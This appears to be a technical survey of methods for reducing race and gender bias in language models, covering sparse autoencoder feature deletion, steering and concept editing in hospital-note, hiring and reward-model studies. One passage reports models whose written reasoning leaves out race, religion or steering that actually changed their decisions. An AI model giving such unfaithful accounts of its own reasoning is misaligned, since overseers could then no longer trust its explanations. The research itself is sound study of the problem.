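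The information was concentrated in a small subset of neurons, but deleting high-impact neurons hardly changed how likely the models were to produce stereotypes. The selection method may explain part of this. Both experiments rank neurons by how well they distinguish the sentences, and AxBench had already shown that a direction can detect a concept well but steer it badly. The ratio is also unstable because it becomes huge whenever the activation in the denominator is near zero. Marks and colleagues instead ranked features by their effect on the answer. D'Souza's task was also harder, because the models were predicting ordinary text rather than choosing between two professions.

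### Why free text is harder

A two-way classifier produces a single number that a circuit search can try to explain, but free text does not. Biased reference letters may call men "brilliant" and women "reliable", though neither word is remarkable by itself, so a researcher would first have to turn the difference into a score. The resulting circuit would explain only that score, and the search could miss features behind bias that appears in other words or in what the letters leave out.

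The classifier also doesn't need gender to predict a profession, so Marks and colleagues could delete 43 of the 46 features behind Gemma's answers with almost no loss in performance after retraining. They didn't test whether the edited model could still follow a story about a man and a woman, which a chatbot would have to do.

Retraining also helped, because deleting the features left Gemma's classifier predicting one profession too often, and refitting a single linear layer corrected this. The equivalent for a chatbot would be fine-tuning after the edit, which takes far more data. If the data contain the same stereotypes, the model can relearn them through its remaining features.

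Finally, people can easily agree that "husband" has no bearing on whether someone is a nurse, but other decisions about what is irrelevant are more open to dispute. In clinical notes, where researchers have since used dictionary features to look for the influence of race, a patient's background can be relevant to one diagnosis and irrelevant to another. A feature for pregnancy reveals the patient's sex, but deleting it would also hide information the doctor needs.

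## Patient race in Gemma 2: bias revealed but hardly reduced

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tried deleting features on clinical text in the instruction-tuned 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, using public dictionaries for a middle layer of each model. In both models they found a feature that responded to Black patients, prison and drug use. Deleting it changed the patients the models invented, but deleting it along with other race features hardly changed the models' judgements about real hospital notes.

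### A feature for race and for prison

To find a feature for patient race, Ahsan and Wallace ran discharge notes from a Boston hospital through the models and recorded which features were active. They trained a probe (a simple classifier) to predict whether a patient was Black or white from those features, then chose the feature that best predicted that a patient was Black. Only 4.3% of the notes mention race, so the probe mostly had to rely on indirect clues. Of the five most predictive features in the 2B model, only the first was explicitly about race. The other four included one for diagnoses and symptoms and one for dementia and other conditions of old age.

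Neuronpedia's feature names were little help here, because they describe the general text that activates each feature. The same feature can respond mostly to something else in a discharge note, which is full of abbreviations, doses and stock phrases. Ahsan and Wallace therefore rewrote the names using passages from clinical notes. Their search for a feature for white patients shows the problem, because the candidates in the middle layers fired on any use of "white", including "white blood cell", a routine phrase in hospital records.

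Even the rewritten names were incomplete. The 2B model's feature was renamed "Term 'African-American' ethnicity", but the passages that activated it most also mentioned incarceration, gunshot wounds and cocaine. Anyone choosing features by name would have thought it represented only race. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Its top passages included a patient jailed for armed robbery and another whose son was in prison. Since the association appeared in a different model with a different dictionary, it probably isn't an artifact of how one autoencoder divided up the activations.

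### Raising the feature

To see whether the feature could affect a decision, Ahsan and Wallace steered with it while the models judged whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 in the 9B model. Steering with a feature for white patients changed little.

In one example, the unsteered 2B model wrote that the note didn't mention race and that the patient was not at risk. With the feature turned up, it wrote that the patient was African American and at risk.

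These effects are very large, but they probably overstate how much the models rely on race. The feature also fires on prison and gunshot wounds, so adding its direction may suggest a violent past without any inference from race. The comparison with the white feature doesn't rule this out, and that feature also came from a later layer (19 instead of 12 in the 2B model, and 31 instead of 20 in the 9B model) because Ahsan and Wallace couldn't find a clean one in the middle layers. Changing only the patient's stated race in the note is a more direct test, and when they did this for other questions, the differences were far smaller.

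### Reasons that leave out race

Ahsan and Wallace also searched the models' written reasoning about belligerence for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial", and found none in either model. In the example above, the steered model justified its answer by citing the patient's stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. This explanation left out the steering, which had caused the answer to change.

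Steering is an artificial way to test this, because the notes contained no statement about race that the models could cite. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found the same kind of omission by editing the text instead. They had a language model suggest attributes that might affect a decision and write versions of each application with and without them. They counted an attribute as unmentioned if the tested model's reasoning gave it as a justification in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

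In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application gave the applicant a minority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as acceptable in the other. Race had effects of a similar size when several models screened job applicants, and the models favoured names associated with Black people.

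If a model's written reasoning can't be trusted to mention race, that is a good reason to look at its activations. In Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*, Ahsan suggests that an active race feature could alert a doctor that race is affecting the model's answer. But the feature would be active for any note that calls the patient African American, whether or not that affects the answer.

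### Invented patients

Ahsan and Wallace first tried to reduce bias in a simple task. They asked the models to make up a short case description of a patient with a given condition, including the patient's race. They generated 500 descriptions for each condition and counted how many of the patients were Black, then repeated this with the race feature set to zero. For comparison, they added a sentence to the prompt telling the models to avoid demographics that merely reflect stereotypes about the condition.

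| Condition | Model | Share of Black patients | With the feature deleted | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 46% | 64% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 52% | 71% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 73% | 84% |

Deleting a single feature lowered the share by an average of 34 percentage points, compared with 18 for the prompt. This is one of the few direct comparisons in which a dictionary feature beat a prompt. However, Ahsan and Wallace picked conditions on which the feature was strongly active, which favoured it.

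The task may also suit this feature because the model has to write down a race, and a feature that promotes the words "African-American" can directly affect which one it writes.

The ideal share is also unclear. Gestational hypertension and fibroids are more common among Black women, so an equal split between groups wouldn't match the real patient population. But 99% is clearly exaggerated, and 73% is probably still too high.

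### Decisions about real notes

The harder tests used real hospital notes. For each of the same three conditions, Ahsan and Wallace collected 223 to 437 notes and asked the model whether the patient was at risk. They removed notes that discussed the condition openly, because those would have made the question trivial. They made two versions of each remaining note that differed only in whether they described the patient as African American or white.

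A fourth test used Q-Pain, a set of invented cases in which the patient should always receive pain medication. Ahsan and Wallace made 100 pairs of these, changing the patient's name as well as the stated race.

They didn't want to stop the models from representing race, since it can be medically relevant. But these questions were about the evidence in one patient's history, so how common a disease is in a population shouldn't decide the answers.

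They measured bias from the models' scores for the two possible answers. Let d be the score (logit) for "yes" minus the score for "no". The gap between the two versions is then

$$\Delta = d_{\text{Black}} - d_{\text{white}}$$

A gap of Δ multiplies the odds of "yes" by e^Δ. If the chance of "yes" were 50% for a white patient, it would be about 62% for a Black patient at the largest gap, 0.51, and about 54% at a gap of 0.15.

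Ahsan and Wallace then searched the rewritten feature names for race and ethnicity and checked the results by hand. They found seven features in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model, including some for nationality and language. They estimated each feature's effect on the answer, as SHIFT does, and no effect exceeded about 0.07. Finally, they set all the race features to zero, first in the middle layer and then in five layers at once.

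| Task | Model | Gap before the edit | Change in d, one layer | Change in d, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 0.18 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The percentages measure how much the edit changed d for individual cases, not how much it narrowed the gap between races, so low percentages don't prove that the edit failed. Suppose d is 4.2 for a Black patient and 4.0 for a white one. Lowering the first score to 4.0 would remove the bias but change that score by less than 5%. The gaps are better evidence. They stayed the same in three of the five tests and fell by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension. About nine-tenths of the largest gap remained.

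A one-sentence prompt telling the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better than the deletions, significantly reducing the gap in four of the five tests. For cocaine abuse it overcorrected, making the 2B model more inclined to answer "yes" for white patients. Ahsan told Northeastern that a prompt makes an unbiased answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one, so relying on it involves some blind faith. That concern is fair, but the deletions gave no guarantee either.

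Ahsan and Wallace didn't measure whether deleting the features harmed the model's other abilities. It probably did little harm, since the edit hardly changed the answers. They also didn't compare the edit with a labelled steering vector.

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) used labelled race directions to reduce bias in decisions such as university admissions. They either projected the directions out or gave every applicant in a batch the same average value along them. Prompting didn't work in their tests. However, their edits could fail to generalise when they changed the prompt's template or stated race explicitly.

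On the pain questions, the 2B model leaned towards giving medication to Black patients, while the 9B model leaned towards white patients, as studies have found human doctors do. More recent models show little sign of either bias. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models, 14 of them on Q-Pain, and made 1,386 comparisons between white men and patients of other races or sexes. No difference remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

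Young and Matthews also used a less sensitive measure. They counted the models' answers, whereas Ahsan and Wallace compared the scores behind the answers, which can differ without changing any decisions. Young and Matthews warn that their results for opioid decisions are less precise than those for pain ratings. They could have missed a small bias like the one in Gemma 2.

### Why the gap remained

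Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be easy to locate in a simple task but spread out and entangled with clinical concepts in a realistic one. If so, deleting the race features would leave much of the information about race in the model, and deleting the clinical features as well would damage its medical reasoning. Someone would also have to work out whether each clinical feature was a proxy for race, which interpretability tools are supposed to reveal.

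In the tests on hospital notes, the two versions of each note differed only in the stated race. Later layers depend entirely on the residual stream at the edited layer, so if the edit had made the two versions identical there, the model would have given both the same answer. The answers still differed, so information about race must have remained in features that Ahsan and Wallace didn't delete, or in the reconstruction error.

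Race could become entangled with clinical features because attention moves information from the words "African-American" to later tokens before the middle layer. When the note mentions cocaine, a feature for drug abuse might then be slightly more active than in the version with a white patient. That feature's label wouldn't mention race, and a doctor would want the model to keep the feature.

Other studies support the idea that race is spread out. In the earlier *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that on clinical tasks, gender was concentrated in the middle MLP layers, where they could change it reliably, while race was spread over several tokens and layers. In *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained separate probes on clinical sentences that state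 race and on sentences that only hint at it, for example by mentioning an interpreter. The first probes pointed to words such as "African" and "Asian", and the second to countries such as Haiti and Russia.

Hu and colleagues then asked models to guess patients' race from the hints. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Suppressing neurons for explicit racial terms eliminated these errors, but suppressing neurons for countries and languages left some of them. This is weaker evidence about medical decisions, because the model's task was to name a race, and suppressing a neuron that promotes the word "Asian" will make that answer rarer.

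Alternatively, the dictionary may have contained the race information, but Ahsan and Wallace chose the wrong features. They selected features by name, and Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, got better results by selecting for effect. Shan and Mueller had Gemma 2 9B assign a race to each item in lists of names and professions. They used the lists of names to choose the 100 features in each layer with the largest estimated effect on the answer. Deleting these features reduced the racial skew in the professions by 34.2% and lowered accuracy on the names by only 2.1%. Deleting one set of features chosen for their correlation with race lowered accuracy on the names by 14.5% and hardly reduced the skew.

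The features with the largest effects mostly responded to formal and technical language, so a search for feature names about race would have missed them. But Shan and Mueller deleted far more than nine features. They also measured skew as the distance from an even split between races, so an edit that only made the model's guesses about professions more random would also have scored well. The skew increased for some jobs, including janitor and carpenter.

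The reconstruction error is a third candidate. In one test, deleting the race features changed d by only 0.01%. Replacing activations with an imperfect reconstruction usually has a larger effect, which suggests that Ahsan and Wallace kept the error in place. Any information about race in the error would then have survived. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) showed that a simple linear formula can predict much of the error from the original activation. One of its examples was layer 20 of Gemma's 9B model, the middle layer that Ahsan and Wallace edited. The predictable part of the error may contain concepts that the dictionary failed to learn, though nobody has shown that race is one of them.

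The dictionaries may also have been poorly suited to the task. They were trained on base models reading general text, but Ahsan and Wallace applied them to instruction-tuned models reading hospital notes. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries for layer 20 of both Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These explained 15–20% more of the variance than the public dictionaries and left less linearly predictable error. They contained features for topics such as infectious mononucleosis, whereas the examples from a public dictionary included features for the words "often" and "get". O'Neill and colleagues didn't look for race features, and their exam questions differ a lot from discharge notes.

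In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) trained dictionaries on 200,000 hospital notes. Their models predicted whether a patient would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. A language model labelled the features using clinical passages and marked those that reflected formatting, such as templates or separators. Mu and Chen subtracted these features, kept the reconstruction error, and fine-tuned the later layers on the edited activations. The resulting models predicted deaths better than ordinary fine-tuned ones. However, formatting such as a line of dashes has no medical meaning, so it is much easier to remove safely than something entangled with a patient's history.

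Researchers may also be unable to correct a model's output using information that the model clearly represents. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether Qwen 2.5 7B recognised patients who needed urgent care. A probe on the model's activations scored urgent cases above routine ones 98.2% of the time, but the model's answers identified only 65 of 144 urgent cases. Turning up 20 dictionary features associated with urgency corrected none of the 79 misses.

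Basu and colleagues' autoencoder was weak, though. They trained it on only 62,662 activations, and an average of 1,455 features were active per token, so it was hardly sparse. Turning up random features changed no classifications either. A vector built from labelled cases did better, correcting 19 of the misses and making 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong, but they tested it on those same cases.

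### Separating the explanations

An experiment could separate these explanations by exchanging parts of the activations between the two versions of a note. To keep the tokens aligned, the versions should use race labels with the same number of tokens. Let R be the set of race features already chosen, and write δ for the Black version's value minus the white version's. At each token, the difference between the activations is then

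$$\delta\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i \in R} \delta f_i\,\mathbf{v}_i \;+\; \sum_{i \notin R} \delta f_i\,\mathbf{v}_i \;+\; \delta\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

The researcher would run the Black version, replace one of these three parts with its value from the white version, and measure how much of the gap disappears. Replacing all three at every token must remove the whole gap, so doing this checks the method. Because the parts may interact, the researcher should also replace them in pairs.

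If replacing the error removes most of the gap, the dictionary has missed the relevant information. If replacing the unchosen features removes most of it, the next step is to rank those features by their individual effects and read the passages that activate them. Finding features that respond to race or its proxies would mean the original selection was incomplete, while finding features for drug use, blood pressure or other clinical facts would support Ahsan and Wallace's explanation.

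Repeating the test with a dictionary trained on the instruction-tuned model and clinical notes would show whether the old dictionary was at fault. If it was, more of the gap should pass through features that are recognisably about race, and deleting them should reduce the bias. If the gap still passed through clinical features, a better dictionary wouldn't be enough to reduce the bias.

When a note states the patient's race, a simpler remedy is to delete those words before the model reads it. Most real notes don't state race, so the experiment would also need pairs of notes that differ in a name, a language or another indirect clue.

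## Hiring decisions and gender associations: bias directions found without a sparse autoencoder

Editing activations has removed most of a racial gap in hiring decisions, which deleting features failed to do for hospital notes. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) did this without a sparse autoencoder, using a labelled direction computed from short invented texts and tested on real résumés. Both researchers had earlier used sparse autoencoder features to remove gender from the profession classifier. Their hiring result is the baseline for sparse autoencoder methods to beat when the bias is already known.

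### Anti-bias prompts in realistic hiring

Earlier studies had found that telling a model to ignore race and gender was enough to make its hiring decisions fair. Karvonen and Marks began by confirming this. They gave models 111 résumés from information technology workers, changed only the details that signalled race or gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fairness. Averaged over the four instructions, the interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by about 2 percentage points or less in four open models.

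They then added realistic details, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture copied from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any setting was about 12 points, and the gaps always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Deleting every phrase about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

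It was hard to predict which prompts would fail. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, found a similar failure in Japanese. Five models scored 60 résumés from 1 to 10, each under 12 male and 12 female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average, and an instruction to disregard gender made no meaningful difference overall. With the instruction, the gap shrank by about a quarter in GPT-4o but grew in Llama 3.3 70B. Replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly all of the gap, though GPT-4o then refused 42% of the requests.

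Newer models may be less biased. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.1 points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap for race or gender. However, the prompts gave only the company, job title, location and date, and Karvonen and Marks's models had also appeared fair until their prompts described the company's culture.

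### Moving both groups to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks took their labelled texts from a set of 116 templates that a language model had written about decisions such as hiring and lending. The templates state or imply a person's race and gender, so the same text can describe a Black or a white person. For one attribute and one layer, let **m**₊ and **m**₋ be the mean activations over the two groups. The direction is

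$$\mathbf{u} = \frac{\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{d}\|}, \qquad \mathbf{d} = \frac{\mathbf{m}_+ - \mathbf{m}_-}{\boldsymbol{\sigma}}$$

The numerator of **d** is the ordinary difference-in-means vector. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation σ, which the paper calls whitening, stops a few coordinates with very large values from dominating the direction.

The edit, called affine concept editing, moves every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along **u**:

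$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbf{m}_+\cdot\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{m}_-\cdot\mathbf{u}\big), \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u} - b)\,\mathbf{u}$$

Suppose the group means have projections of 4 and −2 on **u**, with a midpoint of 1. The edit subtracts 2.5**u** from an activation with a projection of 3.5 and adds 4**u** to one with a projection of −3, leaving both at 1. Every activation now has the same projection, so the projection no longer indicates the group. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for race and gender together, at every token and in every layer.

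Adding a steering vector, by contrast, leaves the information about gender in place. If a researcher adds the same vector to the activations for a male and a female candidate, the difference between the two sets of activations at that layer stays the same. The addition may still shift the model's answers.

Affine editing also leaves some of that information. *LEACE* (2023), an earlier method for erasing concepts, gives the two groups identical mean activations, so no linear classifier can distinguish them. Editing along a whitened direction doesn't generally make the means identical. For example, if the group means differ by (3, 4) and the two coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 4, the whitened direction is proportional to (3, 1). Equalising the projections on it leaves the means differing by (−0.9, 2.7), more than half the original distance. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure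 and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) points out that even identical means don't prevent a nonlinear classifier from distinguishing the groups. Its method trains a network to try to remove the nonlinear traces, but it also needs texts labelled by gender or race.

### Why zero was the wrong target

Karvonen and Marks had first tried projecting the directions out, which is the same edit with b set to zero. This worked on Gemma 2 27B and Mistral but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

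The two edits remove the same information, since each gives every activation the same projection. Their results differ only by the constant vector b**u**, which can be large. If the group means had projections of 104 and 98, moving them to the midpoint would shift each by 3, while projecting out would shift them by about 100 and give the later layers activations unlike any they had processed in training. Karvonen and Marks suspect that Gemma 3 was sensitive because its activations are exceptionally large, but they didn't test this.

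Most dictionary features are inactive on most text, so zero is close to a feature's average value. Shan and Mueller therefore argue that zeroing is a principled edit for features but not for raw activations.

### What the edit achieved and what it changed

After the edit, the gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5, even though the direction was found using invented texts and tested on real résumés. This difference was deliberate, to test whether the edit would generalise, because Nguyen and Tan's race edits had often failed when the prompt's template changed.

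The edit also reduced bias when the résumé had no name. In one test, candidates belonged to an alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the first group, which deleting names would not have prevented. The edit removed most of the difference.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
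|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

General knowledge scores fell by less than half a point in Mistral and Gemma 2, and by 1 to 4 points in Gemma 3. The changes in interview rates in the realistic setting are more worrying. Karvonen and Marks attribute them mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't fully explain the result for Gemma 3 12B. Even if its racial gap had been 12 points, Black candidates would have had a rate of about 60% before the edit, and afterwards the average for all candidates was 67%. The edit made the model more lenient towards everyone, which a bias score based on differences between groups doesn't measure. In the simple setting, no model's rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

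### Other tests of labelled directions

Labelled directions have worked less well on other tasks. In *DSO*, Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two workers an ambiguous pronoun referred to. They calculated the absolute difference between the rates of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers for each occupation, then averaged across occupations.

| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
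|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60.4% | 53.5% | 58.5% |
| Anti-bias prompt | 50.7% | 44.3% | 52.4% |
| Adding a labelled vector | 34.1% | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| Edit learned by reinforcement | 5.9% | 6.6% | 26.9% |

The labelled vector clearly beat the prompt in only one of the three models. In a version of Llama that reads images, both the vector and the prompt made the bias worse. The last row is the paper's own method, DSO, which scales and shifts individual coordinates. It learns these adjustments by trial and error, with a reward for answers that go against whichever stereotype the model currently favours for that occupation. It needs only 600 examples, but someone must label which answers are stereotyped. It also raised the smaller Qwen model's rate of "don't know" answers from 13.6% to 45.6% on questions with a clear answer.

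A prompt can also reduce bias more effectively than projecting out a labelled direction. Li and colleagues tested both methods in Qwen2.5-7B on BBQ's questions about age. When the unsteered model picked a person, it followed the stereotype 51.5% of the time. A one-line prompt lowered this to 46.1%, while projecting out the labelled direction raised it to 55.2% and made the model pick a person less often.

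Steering has worked better against dialect bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) measured how strongly six models prefer standard English when continuing a text in African American English. On every measure, activation steering reduced the bias more than prompting or fine-tuning did, but the steered models still often switched to standard English.

### Letting the model sort the examples

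Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, replaced human labels with the model's own answers. They gave a model sentences about people and asked which gender each described. For a sentence x, they computed

$$s_x = P_x(\text{female}) - P_x(\text{male})$$

where each probability is summed over a list of next words, such as "she" and "woman" or "he" and "man". A score above 0.05 put the sentence in the female group F, a score below −0.05 put it in the male group M, and the rest counted as neutral. With **h**ₓ for the activation at the last token and **h̄**₀ for the average over neutral sentences, the female vector is

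$$\mathbf{v}_F = \frac{\sum_{x \in F} s_x\,(\mathbf{h}_x - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_0)}{\sum_{x \in F} s_x}$$

Sentences that the model scores as more female get more weight in the average. If the group had two sentences, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the first would get 90% of the weight. The male vector is computed the same way, and the gender vector is the difference between the two after each is rescaled to length one.

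Every layer gives a candidate vector. Cyberey and colleagues kept the one whose projections best matched the sign of the model's scores on new sentences, and projected it out only at that layer.

The bias score is the root mean square of s, so a model that always named one gender with certainty would score 1. Averaged over eight open models, the score fell from 0.57 to 0.18 with the weighted vector and to 0.28 with a difference-in-means vector. The results ranged from almost complete removal in Mistral Nemo (0.65 to 0.02) to a partial reduction in OLMo 2 (0.63 to 0.37). In Ministral 8B, difference in means did slightly better than the weighted vector.

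Cyberey and colleagues define difference in means using the same model-sorted groups as their own method. Comparing the two therefore shows the benefit of the weighting and the neutral baseline, but not how the method would compare with a vector built from human labels.

The score is also a doubtful measure of bias. About half of the sentences kept explicitly gendered words, and correctly identifying "she" as female raises the score. A low score could therefore mean that the model no longer interprets such words correctly. Cyberey and colleagues report no test of general ability that might reveal such damage.

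In other tests, closer to ordinary use, they asked Qwen-1.8B what job a person with a given first name had in a given industry. After the edit, the differences between male and female names shrank for most of the job titles with the largest gaps, which included "software engineer", "nurse" and "doctor".

The vector needed an adjustment for a third task, in which the model chose a pronoun to complete a sentence. Most sentences had a positive projection, even those where the model preferred "he". Zero was evidently not the neutral point, so moving every projection to zero corrected the male-leaning sentences too little. Subtracting the average activation of a third of the new sentences and steering more strongly brought more of the scores close to zero. Affine editing avoids this problem by using a midpoint instead of zero, but that midpoint could also be wrong for a different kind of text.

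The method avoids annotation, but it relies on a good deal of prior knowledge. Someone had to decide that gender was the problem, list the words for it, write prompts to ask about it, and find sentences that vary by gender. ChatGPT wrote those sentences using lists of words associated with each gender.

### Acting out a known preference

*Discovering Bias in Latent Space* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents SteerFair, a method designed for models that prefer an answer because of its position. The method needs no labels for the correct answers. IDEFICS, a model that reads text and images, answered 85% of two-option science questions correctly when the right answer was always option A, and 34% when it was always option B.

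The method starts from a list of rules the model might be following, such as "always choose the first option". It then answers unlabelled questions according to each rule, so it doesn't need the correct answers. Under the first-option rule, the question "Is Yosemite in California? Answer yes or no" gets the answer "yes", and the same question ending in "no or yes" gets the answer "no".

Adila and colleagues ran these examples through the model and recorded the output of each attention head at the last token. For each rule, they took the first principal component, the direction along which the recorded outputs vary most. They converted the directions for all m rules into vectors **q**ⱼ of length one at right angles to each other, so that similar rules wouldn't count twice, and averaged them:

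$$\tilde{\mathbf{v}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{q}_j$$

While the model answers, SteerFair subtracts a multiple of this vector from the outputs of selected heads and restores their original length.

The comparison was with Inference-Time Intervention, a steering method that learns from questions with known answers. The table averages results from three models on two sets of questions. The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across different orders or positions of the answers.

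| Method | Average accuracy | Average spread |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.1% | 15.6 points |
| Supervised, 100 labels | 57.1% | 17.2 points |
| Supervised, 500 labels | 58.0% | 11.9 points |
| SteerFair | 59.2% | 6.4 points |

According to the paper's abstract, SteerFair surpasses the supervised method with 100 labels by 10.86 accuracy points, but that figure is the difference in spread, and average accuracy rose by only about 2 points. Compared with the supervised method with 500 labels, SteerFair had a smaller spread in three of the six cases and a larger one in the other three. In one case, its spread was only 0.6 points but its accuracy on yes-or-no questions was 50%, so the model may have become consistent without doing better than chance. SteerFair also helped less when questions had more options.

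Someone has to think of the bias first, and it has to be simple enough to act out. A rule such as "always choose the woman" would work in the same way, but following it requires a label for which option is the woman, though not for which answer is correct.

### A known attribute or a trained dictionary

| Method | What someone must specify | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Affine editing | The attribute | A small set of texts labelled by group |
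| Probability weighting | The attribute, words for it and a question about it | Unlabelled sentences that vary in it |
| SteerFair | The rule behind the bias | Unlabelled questions |
| Dictionary features | Which features to edit | A trained autoencoder for each edited layer |

For a bias as familiar as race or gender, the labelled direction takes less compute and is easier to apply throughout the model. It may also be more complete, because it includes the parts of gender that a dictionary splits over many features, absorbs into narrower ones or fails to represent. The difference between two group means equals the sum, over all features, of the difference in mean activation times the feature's decoder direction, plus the difference in mean reconstruction error.

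None of these studies tests a labelled direction and dictionary features on the same bias-reduction task. The hiring result is hard to compare with the failure on hospital notes because Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, while the clinical study deleted seven to nine features in at most five layers. The models, prompts and decisions also differed. Templeton and colleagues compared the two methods in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they worked about equally well at making the model bring up gender bias, which is a different task from reducing bias.

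Shan and Mueller came close with their experiments on race and gender in Gemma 2 9B, but they compared only ways of choosing features. Deleting the features with the largest effects on gendered names reduced the gender skew in the model's guesses about professions by 6.1%. The same selection method increased the skew in guesses about the education each profession requires by 75.5%, because the model then answered "Bachelor's" for almost everything. Choosing features by correlation instead reduced the education skew by 30.7%.

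A fair comparison would use the same model, labelled texts and résumés for both methods. Researchers would compute the direction and choose the features from those texts, edit the same layers, and report the gap, the overall interview rate and a capability test result for each method.

A dictionary could still work better where the labelled texts are confounded, as they were with the male professors and female nurses. It could also work better when nobody has thought of the bias, because tracing a decision back to its features doesn't require anyone to name an attribute beforehand.

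Karvonen and Marks tried something similar in an appendix. They took models that still looked fair in the simple setting and ranked dictionary features by their estimated effect on the choice between "yes" and "no". Models with more race and gender features near the top tended to become more biased once realistic details were added. The ranking could have given an early warning of this bias, but they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and the ranking did not reliably predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

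A search method by Arcuschin and colleagues can find even biases that no one has named in advance, without access to the model's activations. A language model reads only 30 résumés or applications per task, suggests attributes to test, then adds or removes each one to see whether decisions change. In tests that partly used Karvonen and Marks's résumés, the search found effects that earlier manual studies had not covered, including those of English proficiency and writing formality. One model, QwQ-32B, had an interview offer rate 4 percentage points higher for candidates with better Spanish.

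This search misses any attribute that the language model doesn't generate, just as a dictionary misses any concept it has no feature for. But the search works on commercial models whose weights are private. If the weights are available, the paired versions it produces can be used as the labelled texts for affine editing.

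## Features chosen automatically: reward models, BBQ answers and image models

In most of the dictionary experiments so far, a person or a language model read descriptions of features and decided which ones to edit. Several newer systems choose features with a statistic instead, such as how closely a feature's activation tracks a writing style, a correct answer or a person's gender. This saves reading and avoids relying on descriptions that may be inaccurate. The selection is still supervised, because calculating any of these statistics requires examples that someone has labelled, scored or written for the purpose.

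### Format bias in reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, then use its scores to train a chatbot, which learns to produce responses that score highly. If the responses people preferred also tended to be longer or better laid out, the reward model can learn to reward length or layout. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove a preference for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type.

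They measured this bias with RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model scores a correct response above an incorrect one. Compared with the incorrect response, the correct one has better formatting in the Easy part, the same formatting in the Normal part, and worse formatting in the Hard part. Six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 88% on the Easy part but only 46% on the Hard part, which is worse than guessing.

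To find the responsible features, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and copy each one without the markup. They averaged every feature's activation over the tokens of each version and took the difference. For feature j, let mⱼ be the mean difference over the 500 pairs and uⱼ its variance, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across all features. The score is

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{m_j}{u_j + \varepsilon}$$

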